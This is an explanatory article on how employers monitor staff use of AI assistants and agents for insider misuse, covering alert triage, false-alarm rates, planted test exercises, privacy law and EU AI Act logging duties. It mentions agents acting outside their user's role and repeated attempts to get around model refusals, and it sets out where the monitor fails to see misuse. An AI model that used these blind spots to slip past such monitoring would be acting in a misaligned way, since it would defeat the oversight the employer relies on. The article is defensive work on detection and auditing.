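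The model that writes the session summary can reduce the reviewers' workload if it is also allowed to dismiss alerts. Suppose it correctly dismisses 90% of the false alerts and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones. The reviewers then have ten false alerts a day, which take 1.7 hours to check, and overall recall falls from 80% to 72%. This would be worthwhile for most employers, because three tired reviewers would probably miss more real alerts than the model would wrongly dismiss.

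Flags also accumulate against innocent people. Over a month of 20 working days, each employee has 200 sessions. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

About 8% of staff, or 160 people, would have three or more flags in a month, so three flags would be a bad trigger for an investigation. In practice, false alarms would cluster in certain jobs, such as security and medical research. This makes them easier to handle, because a reviewer can settle many similar alerts from one project together.

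### What the system catches and misses

Insider misuse is misuse by someone with legitimate access. A system like this should be good at catching large transfers of data out of the organisation, because the employer can count records and see where they go without interpreting the prompts. It should also catch agents that act outside their user's role, such as a programmer's agent that opens the payroll system.

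Repeated refused requests are another useful sign, and Zhang and colleagues count repeated attempts to get around a refusal as a mark of misuse. But the employer has to allow for the person's job. In the competition Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused about one in eight legitimate requests from people defending computer systems, so ten refusals in a week might be normal for a security engineer but very odd for an accountant.

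The system is much weaker against work that looks ordinary. If the programmer asks for help with code they are supposed to write and uses the results for something else at home, the AI logs contain nothing unusual. The other records don't help either, because the access was authorised and no file went anywhere strange. The employer also has no records of AI use on private devices and accounts.

The system also would not show that the name was false, because a weak but honest programmer could leave the same AI logs. The employer has to check identities before hiring to detect that.

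### Testing with planted exercises

An employer can't find out what its monitor misses just by reading random sessions. If one session in 20,000 is malicious and the monitor catches 80% of those, about one unflagged session in 100,000 is malicious. Someone who read 20 unflagged sessions every working day would read 5,000 a year, which would take over 800 hours and give them about a 5% chance of finding a malicious one.

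The alternative is to stage misuse. A few authorised staff act out cases with invented customer records, and the reviewers don't know when. The exercises should include a bulk export, a string of refused requests, an agent acting outside its user's role and a project spread over several weeks. The invented records can carry unique markers so that any system can detect them where they don't belong. Zhang and colleagues recommend similar markers for detecting text that leaks from one customer's session into another's. Someone senior has to approve the exercises and be ready to stop them, so that nobody calls the police or suspends an employee by mistake.

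Each exercise should show where detection failed as well as whether it did. Suppose the team plants 20 cases. Records of 18 reach the log store, the rules and classifier flag 15 of those, and the reviewers escalate 12. Recall is 12/20, or 60%:

18/20 × 15/18 × 12/15 = 60%.

A better classifier could help with only three of the eight misses. Of the other five, two came from missing logs and three from reviewers who dismissed a correct alert. The team can check for missing logs much more often by sending a harmless marked sentence through every approved tool and confirming that it appears in the logs.

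Twenty exercises still give only a rough estimate. With 12 successes, a 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 36% to 81%. The average can also hide large differences between types of misuse. A monitor that caught all ten quick thefts but only two of ten slow projects would have an overall recall of 60%. The employer should report each type separately and add to the totals over several years, provided the monitor hasn't changed much.

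Time to detection should run from the first harmful action until someone stops the activity, because an alert doesn't limit the harm until someone acts on it. Undetected cases also have to count. Suppose the team stops four exercises after 1, 3, 6 and 30 hours and never detects a fifth. The average of the four is 10 hours, but it leaves out the worst case. If the undetected case is counted as the longest, the median of all five is 6 hours. With the earlier cap of 500 records an hour, a thief could take up to 3,000 records in 6 hours and 15,000 in 30.

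Planted cases probably make the monitor look better than it is, since the people who design them tend to think of the same threats as the people who built the monitor. An outside team can help. The employer also has to measure false alarms on its ordinary traffic, because the exercises don't cover them.

### Limits on watching staff

People ask chatbots about their health, debts and disputes with their manager, sometimes on a work account. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an employer to process such data only for a specific purpose and only as far as that purpose requires. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because staff cannot easily refuse. Most would have to rely on a legitimate interest in security and weigh it against the interests of their staff. They will usually also have to assess the risks in writing before they begin systematic monitoring.

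A ban on personal use does not remove these limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an engineer whose employer dismissed him after reading private messages on his work messaging account. The company's rules forbade personal use, but the court still found a violation of his right to private life, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether the company told him beforehand that it might read his messages. They had also not considered whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

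Staff should know which tools the employer monitors, whether anyone may read the text, and what can happen after an alert. The law may require more. In Germany, a works council, which represents the staff, has a say in introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour. New York State requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. Telling people about the logs also deters some of them from trying to steal data.

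An employer can limit monitoring to what is necessary by running most checks on records that contain no conversation text. Microsoft's audit records, for example, identify the files and messages involved but don't include what people wrote. A reviewer can see that an agent read a confidential payroll file and open the conversation only if there is a reason to. Reducing false positives protects privacy as well as saving time, because under the assumptions above, reviewers who opened every flagged session would read at least one from 63% of innocent staff each month.

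The logs need protection. Anthropic does not mask passwords or personal data in its transcripts, so anyone who can read them may see both. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring how much sensitive information the system masks before storing a log, and watching for people who repeatedly open one colleague's logs without good reason. Google's investigation tool can require administrators to justify their actions and get a second person's approval for bulk ones. OpenAI supplies its logs in files that nobody can alter, which helps because administrators may themselves be suspects.

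Suppliers' default retention periods vary widely. Anthropic keeps transcripts of sessions on users' own machines for six years by default. Anthropic says customers can shorten this to as little as 30 days, but it keeps its separate list of account activity for six years regardless. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default. Under the GDPR, a supplier's default does not justify keeping personal data for that long. An employer might reasonably keep conversation text for three months and records without text for a year, with longer periods for open investigations. The employer should set these periods early, because Anthropic can't restore expired transcripts if a customer later chooses a longer period.

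An organisation may still keep conversations that its users have deleted. For example, when a legal hold applies in Google Vault, a Gemini conversation that an employee deletes disappears from their view but remains available to administrators. Employers should explain this to staff, who might otherwise think the conversation is gone.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act adds logging duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring and managing workers (Annex III) and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I). A general chatbot that staff use to draft emails would not normally count as high-risk. The Act calls the organisation that uses a system its deployer.

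| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and inform workers before using it at work |

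These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems under Annex I, they start on 2 August 2028. If a system is already in use by the relevant date, the duties generally apply only if its design later changes significantly. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The GDPR already applies.

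The monitor may be a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, because Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains how the Commission interprets such categories. Its examples include tools that monitor behaviour at work, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The Act exempts some lower-risk systems, but not those that profile people, such as monitoring tools that score behaviour (Faegre Drinker, 2026).

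A model that keeps a suspicion score for each employee would probably fall within the category, while a rule that blocks every export of more than 500 records, whoever requests it, probably would not. Unfortunately, an employer needs a history for each person to detect slow misuse. From December 2027, an employer that introduces such a scoring model should expect to meet the full set of duties, including keeping its logs for six months. Six months is at least 181 days, so Microsoft's default of 180 days would be slightly too short.
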